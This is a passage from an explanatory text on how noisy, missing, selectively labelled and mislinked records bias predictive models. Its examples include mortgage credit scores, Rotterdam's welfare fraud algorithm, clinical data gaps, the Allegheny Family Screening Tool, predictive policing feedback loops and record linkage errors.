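Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the problem in the US mortgage market. They merged the credit bureau TransUnion's records on 50 million anonymised consumers for 2009 to 2017 with property deeds, a marketing company's data on the same people, and public information about the lenders. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score. They inferred whether applicants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by the bureau's income estimates.

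To test a credit score properly, Blattner and Nelson needed to know about the applicants whom lenders had turned down, but nobody can observe whether those people would have repaid a mortgage. They used applicants' other loans instead, and counted an applicant as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within 24 months of applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan of some kind, and among people who did get a mortgage, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default.

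One measure of the score's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. R², which measures how much of the variation in default the score accounts for, was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income applicants.

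Noise may also explain an older finding that credit scores are not calibrated for each group, which analysts often attribute to bias. Blattner and Nelson got the same pattern when they simulated scores with noise but no bias, provided that the groups' underlying risks differed. An organisation therefore can't tell from a failed calibration test whether it has to fix noise or bias.

One possible cause of the lower accuracy was the scoring model itself. US law forbids lenders to use race in these models, so a single formula has to fit everyone, and it may fit the majority best. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models on data from 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities. They used 35 variables for logistic regression and 219 for two methods that combine many decision trees. They also trained a separate model for each group, and in another test reweighted the data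 so that both groups counted equally. Neither change narrowed the accuracy gap much.

The separate models for the two groups relied on similar variables in similar ways. A missed payment, for example, could mean much the same thing in both groups, but one group's files contained less information overall, which is why a better algorithm didn't help.

The files did differ. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were roughly twice as likely to have only one or two. It was also 0.72 for people with a serious past default, compared with 0.82 for people with no default on file, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have a serious one. By a rough calculation, differences in the kinds of file each group had accounted for 46 to 53% of the gap in AUC. For minority applicants, that was 0.025 out of 0.054.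 (Past refusals help to keep files thin, since people who are refused credit build up less of a record.)

The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no default on file, whose first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a disadvantaged group. Inconsistent reporting is one possible reason, but the gap did not shrink when Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records from a specialist bureau to their models. Some lenders, such as payday lenders, don't report defaults to the main credit bureaus, so the same missed payment can appear in one person's file and not in another's. Blattner and Nelson found suggestive evidence for another explanation, that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes and so more often default because of events that can't be predicted from a credit file.

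The study is strong evidence that an input can be noisier for some groups, but weaker evidence that inconsistent recording is the cause. Much of the noise came from files that held little information, and some may come from differences in people's lives rather than in their records.

### What equal precision would change

To estimate how many loans the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson had to model the lender's decision, so the results in this part depend on the model's assumptions as well as on the data. Their lender receives two signals about each applicant. One is the credit score, and the other stands for everything else the lender knows, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The lender weights each signal by its precision, which is 1 divided by its noise variance. If h₁ and h₂ are the precisions of the two signals and h₀ is 1 divided by the true variance, then

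estimate = (h₁ × credit score signal + h₂ × other signal + h₀ × mean) / (h₁ + h₂ + h₀).

With only one signal, this is the same as the formula from the promotion example, because r = h₁ / (h₁ + h₀). The lender approves everyone whose estimate reaches a threshold.

Blattner and Nelson still had to measure how much lenders know about applicants. If lenders knew nothing, borrowers who only just got a loan would default as often as the average borrower. The more lenders know, the more often these marginal borrowers will default compared with the average. Blattner and Nelson identified them using the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators regularly examine whether banks serve poorer areas. Banks approve more loans in those areas shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and three of them default, the default rate among marginal borrowers is 30%.

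The marginal default rates were similar, at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. By the test that Benson and colleagues applied to promotions, this similarity gives no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard. Yet lenders approved only about 35% of minority applicants, compared with more than half of the others.

In the model, noise explains much of that difference. The errors in minority applicants' credit scores have an estimated standard deviation 2.2 times that of the errors in other applicants' scores. Noise on this scale would reduce the AUC by about 5%, close to the measured 7%. This agreement is reassuring because the two estimates come from different methods.

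Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's. Approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of the rise came from applicants the lender would otherwise have rejected even though their true risk was low enough for a loan. The rise fits the promotion example, because when only 35% of a group pass, the bar is above the group's average estimate, which is where noise does harm. The approval gap for low-income applicants narrowed less.

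In another simulation, the lender used only the credit score. Disadvantaged applicants then made up an even more disproportionate share of mistaken rejections, so the other information that lenders collect had been protecting some of them. A lender that automates its decisions using only the score could remove that protection.

The model assumes that risk and noise are normally distributed, that competition reduces lenders' profits to zero, and that the lender knows how noisy each applicant's score is. If the lender doesn't know this, the effect of noise could be smaller or even reversed, judging by the promotion example. The model also leaves out interest rates and relies mainly on loans that refinanced an existing mortgage. The estimates for low-income applicants deserve extra caution because the bank examinations had a statistically weak effect on lending to them. Equal precision would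 not have closed the whole gap, since the model also estimates a higher average default risk for minority applicants. The simulation makes the scores more precise but doesn't address how to collect the data this would require.

### Comments that became numbers

A noisy credit score still roughly measures credit risk, but records can also lose their original meaning when an organisation converts them into model inputs, as happened in the Dutch city of Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds.

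According to the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's official account of the model, the inputs came from two systems that the city kept for other purposes. One handled benefit payments and the other recorded efforts to help people back into work. The model combined 315 inputs in 500 decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1, and the city treated the highest-scoring tenth as high-risk. The label was the result of earlier investigations and grouped honest mistakes with deliberate fraud.

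Caseworkers had recorded their impressions of clients in the back-to-work files, partly in free text. A decision tree cannot process text directly, so the city converted the comments into values it could use. An advisory committee convened by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit criticised the method. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) explains that each note became a yes-or-no value recording only whether a note existed, so a compliment and a complaint in the same field became the same input. *rotterdam risk scores*, by the developer of a public interface to the model, lists other examples. A remark about a person's disposition appears as "True" or "False", and another input is the number of words a social worker wrote, which one of the trees splits at 170.5.

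The damage from such a conversion depends on caseworkers' writing habits. Suppose two teams each look after 1,000 recipients, and 200 recipients in each group have broken a rule. The first team writes a remark about attitude only when something seems wrong. It writes one for 200 people, 80 of whom have broken a rule. The second team writes a remark about everyone. Across both teams, 280 of the 1,200 people with a remark have broken a rule (23%), compared with 120 of the 800 without one (15%).

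A model that is given only whether a remark exists will learn those two percentages. The second team's clients will all score 23%, while the first team's will average 17%, although both groups broke the rules equally often. The model also loses the first team's judgement, because the clients who worried that team had a 40% chance of having broken a rule but score the same 23% as the second team's clients. If the second team serves a neighbourhood where many migrants live, migrants will get higher risk scores because their caseworkers write more remarks.

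In Rotterdam's welfare algorithm, caseworkers' comments intended to help someone could count against them. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) gives the example of a caseworker who notes signs of low self-esteem. The caseworker may have recorded a vulnerability, but the existence of the comment made the model more likely to flag the person as suspicious.

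The lack of a comment could also raise a score. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the trained model and its code, and the city accidentally disclosed the training data. The journalists found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude". When they tested the profile of an Arabic-speaking migrant with little Dutch, the missing comments raised his score by a small but noticeable amount. Perhaps caseworkers found it harder to form an impression of someone they could not easily talk to, though the data do not show why a field was empty.

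Another of the model's inputs recorded the language each recipient spoke, with codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code "0", and the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant. People with that code were over-represented among those with high scores. This is weaker evidence than the test of the attitude comments, because Lighthouse Reports compared people who may have differed in other ways.

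Some inputs were questionable before any conversion. Caseworkers assessed qualities such as assertiveness, and El Aazani and colleagues argue that no scoring protocol can make these judgements fully objective. They advise against using such judgements or free-text notes to select people for investigation. They also warn that a single clash with an official should not affect someone's score forever. One model input was the number of days since the assessment of a person's qualities was last updated, and one split on it is at 1,311 days, more than three and a half years.

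Noise alone would probably not have produced higher scores for people with weak Dutch. If their records had only been less reliable and the model had discounted them properly, their scores would have clustered around the average, and fewer would have reached the top tenth. But in the attitude fields, whether a comment existed depended partly on language skills, so after the conversion a missing comment gave the model information about those skills.

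### Personal traits used directly

Most of the inequality that Lighthouse Reports measured came from the model's use of sex, age, parenthood and language skills as features. The model would have used them even if every caseworker had kept perfect records. To isolate the effect of a trait, the journalists compared the scores for two copies of the training data that differed only in that trait. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other.

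Changing sex alone raised women's average score by almost 0.02, and the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. Changing age alone could move the average from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Giving everyone one child raised the share of people above the high-risk threshold to only 1.09 times the normal share. In the unaltered data, the share of parents above the threshold was almost 1.7 times the normal share, so most of their over-representation came from other characteristics associated with parenthood. When the journalists changed all the inputs for Dutch proficiency together, the model flagged people with weak Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with strong Dutch.

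These comparisons show how the model responded to the traits, not whether the records of those traits were wrong. They also cannot show whether the model overestimated any group's risk, because the city withheld the results of the earlier investigations. In the largest disparity that Lighthouse Reports found, the model flagged the profile of a migrant mother with financial problems more than five times as often as one with the opposite characteristics. The two profiles differed in many inputs at once, so the figure cannot show how much of the disparity came from coding and how much from personal traits.

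The city's own documents conflict on whether the model used age. The Algorithm Register states that the model did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, such as age. But *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces figures from a Rotterdam alderman's letter that rank age as the most important of the 315 inputs, with a relative importance of 100. The figure was 9.9 for being a woman and 15.15 for the time since the city had imposed a language requirement. Relative importance indicates how much the model relied on an input, not whether the input raised or lowered scores.

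The same list shows that in 2021 the city removed sex and several language inputs but kept age and number of children. The attitude fields would still have contained information about language, since people with weak Dutch had fewer comments there. Rotterdam eventually abandoned work on a successor model because it could not rule out that the inputs were related to nationality or origin.

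## Records that are missing for some people

Gaps like the missing comments in Rotterdam's welfare files are common in organisational data and seldom affect everyone equally. Whether a gap biases a model depends on why the data is missing. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) that people may withhold details they expect an organisation to use against them, and that organisations may collect data less systematically from minorities.

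### Three kinds of missing data

Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on the person. If a faulty disk destroys one in twenty of the retail chain's appraisal forms, the remaining forms still represent the whole staff, and a model simply has fewer examples to learn from.

Data are "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on facts that the organisation did record. Suppose the chain's managers skip appraisals for half of the part-timers and a tenth of the full-timers, regardless of how well anyone performs. The average of the grades on file then gives too much weight to full-timers. Because every file records contracted hours, the chain can correct this by averaging the grades separately for part-timers and full-timers, then weighting the two averages by each group's total headcount.

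Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. If a hospital asks patients how much they drink and heavy drinkers tend to leave the question blank, the recorded answers understate how much patients drink. Weighting by age or sex doesn't correct this, because heavy drinkers of every age group and both sexes are less likely to answer.

A statistical test can rule out the possibility that gaps in a data set are completely random. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used one to rule this out in three public data sets, about incomes, reoffending and the passengers of the Titanic. But no test can establish whether gaps depend on the missing values, because it would need those values. Imputation methods, which fill gaps with estimates, generally assume that gaps don't depend on them. To find out, an organisation has to ask the people who keep the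 records or collect some of the missing data.

### When a blank counts as evidence

Most learning methods cannot process an empty field, so developers fill it with a value or add a feature that marks it as empty. Either way, the model can learn from the fact that the field was empty. If the chain promoted 10% of assistants who had an appraisal and 2% of those who had none, a model will learn that a missing appraisal predicts a lower chance of promotion, and it will lower the score of anyone without one. That may be reasonable for full-timers, if managers skip the appraisals of people who are about to leave, but it is not reasonable for part-timers who have no appraisal because their shifts never overlap with the manager's.

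Similarly, a missing test result in a hospital record suggests that the patient seemed well, because doctors order tests for patients who seem ill. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) say in *Potential source of bias in AI models* that it is common to fill in missing results with normal values. They also cite an evaluation which found that 49 of 107 risk prediction tools built on health records did not account for missing data.

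When the definition of an illness depends on a laboratory test, developers often label untested patients as not having it, according to *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024). A patient with an undetected infection then becomes a training example of someone without one because nobody ordered the test.

Chang and colleagues compared how often doctors tested Black and white patients in the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals, in Boston and Ann Arbor. They matched visits by age, sex, main complaint and triage score. In Boston, white patients had a blood culture, a test for bloodstream infection, in 10.3% of visits, and Black patients in 9.5%. If infections were equally common in both groups and the same share of cultures came back positive, the records would contain about 8% fewer infections for Black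 patients than for white patients. The shortfall would be smaller if the extra tests went to white patients who were unlikely to be infected.

Which group is tested more often varies from test to test. Black patients in the same study were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage (19.3% of visits in Boston, against 17.2%). Among 15,601 patients with sepsis in intensive care at the Boston hospital, Pradhan and colleagues found that Black patients were slightly more likely than white patients to have their lactate measured on the first day. How often lactate was measured over the whole stay did not differ significantly by race, but women had about 6% fewer measurements than men. A developer therefore cannot assume that missing tests always disadvantage the same group, and has to check each test the model uses.

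### Patients with incomplete histories

Some people have gaps in their records because they could not get to a doctor. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared health records with patients' own accounts for 134,513 volunteers in All of Us, a US government research programme. (*Nature Health* published the study in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*.) More than half of the volunteers had struggled to afford care or delayed it in the previous year. These volunteers were more likely than the others to be Black, Hispanic, female or young.

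Zink and colleagues assumed that people who reported a condition had it, then checked whether the condition appeared in their records. Among people who reported high blood pressure, it was missing from the records of 47% of those who had trouble getting care and 41% of those who did not. The records of people with access problems lacked 2.0 diagnoses on average, compared with 1.7 for the others. These averages exaggerate the difference in recording, because people with access problems also reported more illness and so had more diagnoses that could be missing. After accounting for the type of condition, the analysis found that poor access reduced the chance that a reported condition was on record by only about 1%, or 2% if the search went back just one year.

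A model trained on patients' records to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within two years worked less well for people with poor access to care. Its true positive rate was 66.4% for people without access problems, 58.2% for those who had struggled with costs and 57.0% for those who had delayed care. When Zink and colleagues added conditions that patients had reported themselves, the rate for people with cost problems rose to 69.4%, which suggests that missing history had caused much of the gap.

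The diabetes result is less certain than the paper's narrow confidence intervals imply. Only 0.6% of the 52,046 people in this part of the study, or about 310, developed diabetes, so a gap of eight or nine points may amount to about ten patients in each group. The AUC did not differ significantly between groups. However, the true gap may be wider, because the diabetes label came from the same records. If people with poor access had diabetes that no doctor diagnosed, the evaluation did not count them as cases the model missed.

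*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review, describes a study of asthma prediction in which 41% of poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children. The model's balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter. Another team deliberately removed data from real patient records so that they knew exactly what was missing. They found that the gaps harmed predictions for Black patients more than for white patients, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

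Records can also be incomplete for people who see plenty of doctors, if those doctors work for unconnected organisations. A hospital can measure this using insurance claims, which cover every visit the insurer paid for. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, linked hospital records to claims in Florida and Louisiana. Hospital records that captured a smaller share of a patient's visits misclassified the patient's conditions and medicines more often.

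### Families with fuller public records

Missing diagnoses can make patients seem healthier than they are. In child welfare, families with fuller records may be the ones at a disadvantage, because much of what an agency records about parents counts as a sign of risk. Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. Its score estimates how likely a child is to experience harm within two years, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. As a proxy for harm, the tool estimates the probability of safety issues so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

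The features come from the county's data warehouse, which includes records from jails, juvenile probation, public benefits programmes, and public mental health and addiction services. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks objects that the warehouse covers families who use public services but not those who pay for help privately. She quotes Erin Dalton, the county's head of data analysis, as saying, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton added that the county still thought the data could help protect children.

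To see how unequal coverage affects the scores, suppose a county receives reports about 1,000 poorer and 1,000 richer families. In each group, 200 families include a parent with a serious drug problem. The chance of serious harm to a child is 10% in these 200 families and 2% in the rest. Public clinics have treated and recorded 160 of the poorer parents with drug problems but only 20 of the richer ones, because most of the other richer parents went to private clinics.

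| | Poorer families | Richer families |
|---|---|---|
| Drug problem | 200 | 200 |
| Drug problem on record | 160 | 20 |
| True average risk | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Average risk predicted by the model | 4.1% | 3.1% |

A model whose only feature is the clinic record predicts a risk of 10% for families with a record and about 3% for families without one. If the county investigates every family with a predicted risk of 10%, it will visit 160 poorer families and 20 richer ones. Every poorer family it visits has a parent with a drug problem, so no record is false. The extra scrutiny harms the poorer families, while children in 180 richer families with the same problem receive risk scores that are far too low.

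ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit, measured how such records affected the real tool. The auditors obtained the model's weights, which Eubanks had asked for without success, and data on referrals from 2010 to 2014. Among people whose other features were identical, those whose alleged perpetrator had a history with the county's behavioural health services scored 0 to 3 points higher on the tool's scale of 1 to 20.

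In the referral data, 97% of households with a Black member and 80% of other households included someone who had been eligible for public benefits. (The version of the tool that the ACLU audited left out some of these features because the data format had changed.) These figures support the claim that coverage differs by race, but most families reported to the hotline appear in the benefits records, so the contrast with families who have no public record applies to a minority of calls.

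The county disputed Eubanks' claim that the tool targets poor families. By her reading of the county's statement, using public services raised the scores of 55% of families. If so, a record of using these services counts against most families but not all. Eubanks regards the extra scrutiny as discriminatory.

The county defends the tool mainly on its accuracy. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with two ethicists it had commissioned that the tool was more accurate than existing decisions, and that not using it would therefore raise significant ethical issues. The department also describes the tool as supporting professional judgement rather than replacing it. But under the policy the ACLU examined, a score of 18 or more for a household with a child under 16 led to an investigation unless a supervisor overrode it.

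Accuracy is a weaker defence of the disputed features than of the tool as a whole. When the auditors retrained the model without the features recording whether someone had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for benefits, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. But these features also explain only a small part of the racial disparity in the audited version. Among referrals with five or more people, removing them narrowed the gap between Black and other households in the share recommended for investigation from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

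The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published the audit. The ACLU reports that the tool's developers have suggested such predictive tools could reduce racial bias in child welfare.

### Outcomes known only for some people

The missing record can also be the label. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, an employer learns whether people perform well only if it hires them, and a benefits agency learns whether people broke the rules only if it investigates them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Rotterdam's welfare model had this problem because its labels came from earlier investigations.

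*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that are hidden from outcomes that never occur. If nobody has checked whether a benefit recipient broke a rule, a later investigation could still reveal it. But a rejected loan applicant has no loan to repay, so there is no repayment outcome to find. Blattner and Nelson therefore had to use rejected applicants' other debts.

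The overall rate of an outcome in a group is

true rate = s × (rate among those selected) + (1 − s) × (rate among those not selected),

where s is the share selected. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 35% of group B, and 5% of the borrowers in each group default. If none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the true rate is 3% in group A and 1.75% in group B. If all of them would have, it is 43% and 66.75%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the repayment records alone cannot narrow the range, which is widest for the group that the lender rejects most often.

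Analysts can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by calculating accuracy or true positive rates only for the people selected, but the results can be wrong for everyone else. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows that nobody can determine these measures for the whole population without further assumptions. Its solution assumes that people with the same recorded features have the same average outcome whether or not the organisation selected them. In lending, analysts can then use borrowers' outcomes to predict those of similar rejected applicants. The assumption fails if loan officers rejected people because of something they noticed in an interview but did not record.

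*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a more cautious method, which allows for every distribution of the missing outcomes consistent with its assumptions. The result is usually a range rather than a single figure.

### Two districts with the same fraud rate

Selective labels can make identical groups look different. Suppose a benefits agency serves two districts of 10,000 recipients each, and 5% of recipients in each commit fraud. The agency checks 800 people in North and 200 in South, chosen at random within each district, and every result is correct.

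| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who commit fraud | 500 | 500 |
| Checks | 800 | 200 |
| Cases found | 40 | 10 |
| Cases found / all recipients | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Cases found / checks | 5% | 5% |

If developers label recipients with a proven case as positive and everyone else as negative, the training data contain four times as much fraud in North as in South. This counts the 9,200 unchecked people in North and the 9,800 in South as honest. In the earlier formula for recorded rates, the share of cases missed (m) is 0.92 in North and 0.98 in South, and the difference comes entirely from how often the agency checked.

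The agency can correct for unequal checking by dividing the number of cases found by the number of checks made, which gives 5% in both districts. To apply the same correction to a model, it would train only on people it checked, including those it cleared. Both corrections require a record of the checks that found nothing. If the agency kept files only on proven cases, it cannot tell whether 40 cases in one district and 10 in the other reflect equal fraud and unequal checking, or equal checking and four times as much fraud in the first.

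A log of checks is not enough if the agency chose whom to check. Suppose officers in South followed up only tip-offs, and found 30 cases in 200 checks. The 15% rate applies to people who had been reported, not to everyone in the district. If the log also gave the reason for each check, the agency could separate random checks from those prompted by suspicion.

*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) concludes that inaccurate labels harm a disadvantaged group if they inflate its apparent fraud rate, but can make outcomes more equal if they lower that rate. The agency's labels therefore harm its poorer recipients if most of them live in North, but protect them if most live in South.

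### How the error carries into new data

If the agency uses the model to plan its next checks, the old imbalance affects the new data, creating a feedback loop. Suppose the agency divides 1,000 new checks in proportion to the cases found last time. North gets 800 checks and South gets 200, the agency again finds about 40 and 10 cases, and the data seem to confirm the model. The imbalance persists but doesn't grow. If the agency instead sends every check to the district with the most cases, it finds about 50 cases in North and none in South, and it collects no new data from South that could reveal the mistake.

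A small difference in fraud rates can lead to a much larger difference in checks when the agency divides each round's checks in proportion to the cases found in the previous round. Suppose the fraud rate is 6% in North and 4% in South, and the agency starts with 500 checks in each. It finds 30 and 20 cases, so it makes 600 and 400 checks in the next round and finds 36 and 16. By the fifth round, North gets about 835 of the 1,000 checks, although its fraud rate is only one and a half times that of South.

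Researchers first studied these loops closely in predictive policing, where software uses crime records to suggest where to send patrols. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) reports their finding that the algorithm predicted crime hotspots in predominantly Black neighbourhoods and so reinforced existing inequities. New arrests there would then become training data.

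*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) models the process mathematically and proves why police can return to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. It also links the severity of the loop to the difference in crime rates between areas. Its remedy changes the system's input data, but not the algorithm, so that the system can learn the true crime rate. Dividing by the number of checks has this effect in the benefits example. The agency would estimate 6% and 4% in every round, and if it allocated checks in proportion to those rates, the split would stay at 600 and 400.

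These simulations may apply less well to real police forces because much crime data does not depend on patrols. Victims report burglaries wherever the police are, whereas drug offences usually enter the records because an officer was there. Ensign and colleagues found that reported incidents weaken the loop but cannot remove it entirely. The same is true in the benefits example. If tip-offs add 24 cases in North and 16 in South each round, the split of checks settles at about 70 to 30 instead of moving towards 100 to 0, which is still more uneven than the 60 to 40 that the fraud rates would justify.

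Real patrols may also deter crime, which would lower the count in heavily patrolled areas and counteract the loop. Commanders can ignore the software, and a force may not retrain it on new arrests. The simulations therefore show that a loop can arise under stated conditions. Whether a given deployment meets those conditions depends on where its training data come from.

The Allegheny tool shows why it is necessary to check whether a tool's scores affected the labels it learned from. The version the ACLU audited had learned from referrals made between 2010 and 2014, before the county introduced the tool, so the tool's scores can have had little effect on those labels. The ACLU warns of a feedback loop because the tool influences investigations, and investigations influence which children a court removes. That risk is greater for any version the county trains on later referrals.

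## Records that differ between departments, sites and years

A model can receive only part of a person's records even when each office keeps its own records complete. A hospital, a laboratory and a benefits office may each hold part of someone's history, and they often share no reliable personal number. Organisations therefore use record linkage, which means deciding which records in different systems belong to the same person, usually by comparing names, birth dates and addresses.

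### How linkage fails some people more often

A missed match leaves one person's records apart, which can hide a borrower's years of punctual payments. A false merge joins the records of different people and can put a stranger's unpaid debt in the borrower's file. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, missed matches occur when an identifier is missing or mistyped, or changes over time, as addresses and married women's surnames do.

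One of the most widely used methods in US health care, named after the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, gives each pair of records points for every field that agrees and deducts points for every field that doesn't:

points for agreement = log₂ [P(agree | same person) / P(agree | different people)]

points for disagreement = log₂ [P(disagree | same person) / P(disagree | different people)]

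Suppose the retail chain links its payroll to its training records using the following values, rounded to whole points, and accepts any pair that scores at least 15.

| Field | Chance of agreeing, same person | Chance of agreeing, different people | Points if it agrees | Points if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +10 | −4 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13 | −6 |
| Address | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6 | −3 |

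An assistant who moves house scores 10 + 13 − 3 = 20, and the chain links the two records. An assistant who marries, takes a new surname and moves scores −4 + 13 − 3 = 6, so the chain doesn't link her records and her training is missing from her file. If women change their names more often than men, more of their training will be missing from the model's data.

Shared surnames cause a different problem. Two strangers with the same surname and birth date also score 20. This seldom happens with rare surnames, but if one person in twenty in a community has the same surname, agreement on it is weak evidence and should add only 4 points. Using the correct value lowers the strangers' score to 14 and prevents the false merge. However, two records of one person with that surname who has moved also score 14, so the chain now misses a true match. Better weights only replace one error with the other,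 and reducing both requires more information, such as a telephone number.

Transliteration also makes records disagree, because two clerks may spell the same Arabic or Chinese name differently in the Latin alphabet. Software that standardises names before comparing them could help, but *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage with a Focus on Linkage Processing* points out that most of it assumes English and is less useful for other languages. In Ontario, researchers linked 86.4% of immigration records to the province's health database, and people born in East Asia had the lowest linkage rates. *Describing the linkages of the immigration, refugees and citizenship Canada permanent resident* attributes this to common surnames such as Lee, Li and Kim, and to short surnames, in which a single wrong letter counts heavily.

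Linkage errors can also distort the label a model is trained to predict. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* reports that the algorithm used to link England's hospital records, when applied to children's intensive care records, missed 4.1% of true matches and made false ones at a rate of 0.2%. If the algorithm fails to connect a child's second stay to the first, the child looks like a new patient, so the linked records understated readmissions by 3.8%. Children from ethnic minorities were more affected, so a model trained to predict readmission from these records would probably underestimate their risk. A later study, *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, found that adding a second matching step based on probabilities made readmission estimates less biased for ethnic minorities.

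Newborn babies' records are hard to link correctly. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports that twins and other multiple births made up about a fifth of the babies linked to the wrong mother, but 2.7% of those linked correctly. Wrong links and missed links were also both more common among babies who were not white.

*Data Linkage*, a 2010 review, found 14 studies that compared linkage rates between ethnic or racial groups. Seven reported lower rates for minorities, five found no difference, one found lower rates for Australian-born mothers, and in one the result depended on the method. Differences by location were more consistent. Of 14 studies that examined location, 13 found that linkage quality varied between hospitals or regions.

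*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between databases in Indiana. The study compared the Fellegi–Sunter method of linking records with human reviewers' judgements on 62,000 pairs of records. The method found fewer true matches in newborn screening data than in the statewide health network for Asian, Black and white patients alike. The study is weaker evidence about differences between racial groups, because it assigned a pair to a group only if both records gave the same race, which left out many of the messiest pairs. Its abstract and results also disagree on the lowest true positive rate for any racial group (0.85 and 0.58).

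### An experiment with Chinese and German names

Ordinary records rarely allow a fair comparison of matching programs, because nobody knows for certain which records belong together. Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023), in *Through the Fairness Lens*, built a test with known answers. They took a public list of computer science academics and kept the 2,061 who worked in China and the 1,595 in Germany. They then copied the list, randomly added, removed or replaced characters in the copied names, and had eleven programs match the two lists using name and country. The table gives the results for five of the programs.

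| Program | True positive rate, China | True positive rate, Germany | Precision, China | Precision, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto (neural network) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| GNEM (neural network) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| MCAN (neural network) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All five neural networks in the experiment missed more of the true matches in China. Shahbazi and colleagues argue that the networks learned to treat small differences between names as signs of different people because Chinese names look more alike in English spelling. Logistic regression, random forests and two other simpler methods missed fewer of the true matches in China, though the difference was smaller.

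The gap in precision is less reliable. To make the Chinese group clearly larger, Shahbazi and colleagues deleted 80% of the non-matching pairs that included someone in Germany. With fewer non-matching pairs, a program can make fewer false merges, regardless of the names. If the deleted pairs resembled the rest, restoring them would lower Ditto's precision for Germany from 0.94 to about 0.76, almost the same as for China. The deletion doesn't directly affect the true positive rates, which count only true matches.

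The same team matched an invented passenger list against an invented no-fly list on which Black people were over-represented. The neural networks' matches were wrong 17 to 31% of the time for Black passengers and 5 to 22% of the time for white passengers, depending on the network. The simpler programs made no errors. These tests show that the choice of software can determine which group is harmed, but they used artificial typing errors in tidy tables, so they provide little evidence about mismatches caused by marriages or house moves.

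### Correct records that do not fit together

Correctly linked records can still produce a false result if two agencies measure the same fact differently. This happened in Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government introduced in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The welfare agency calculated benefits from people's earnings in each fortnight, while the tax office held totals for the year. The scheme spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights. If this gave a higher figure than the earnings a person had reported, the scheme treated the difference as a sign of overpayment, which the person then had to disprove.

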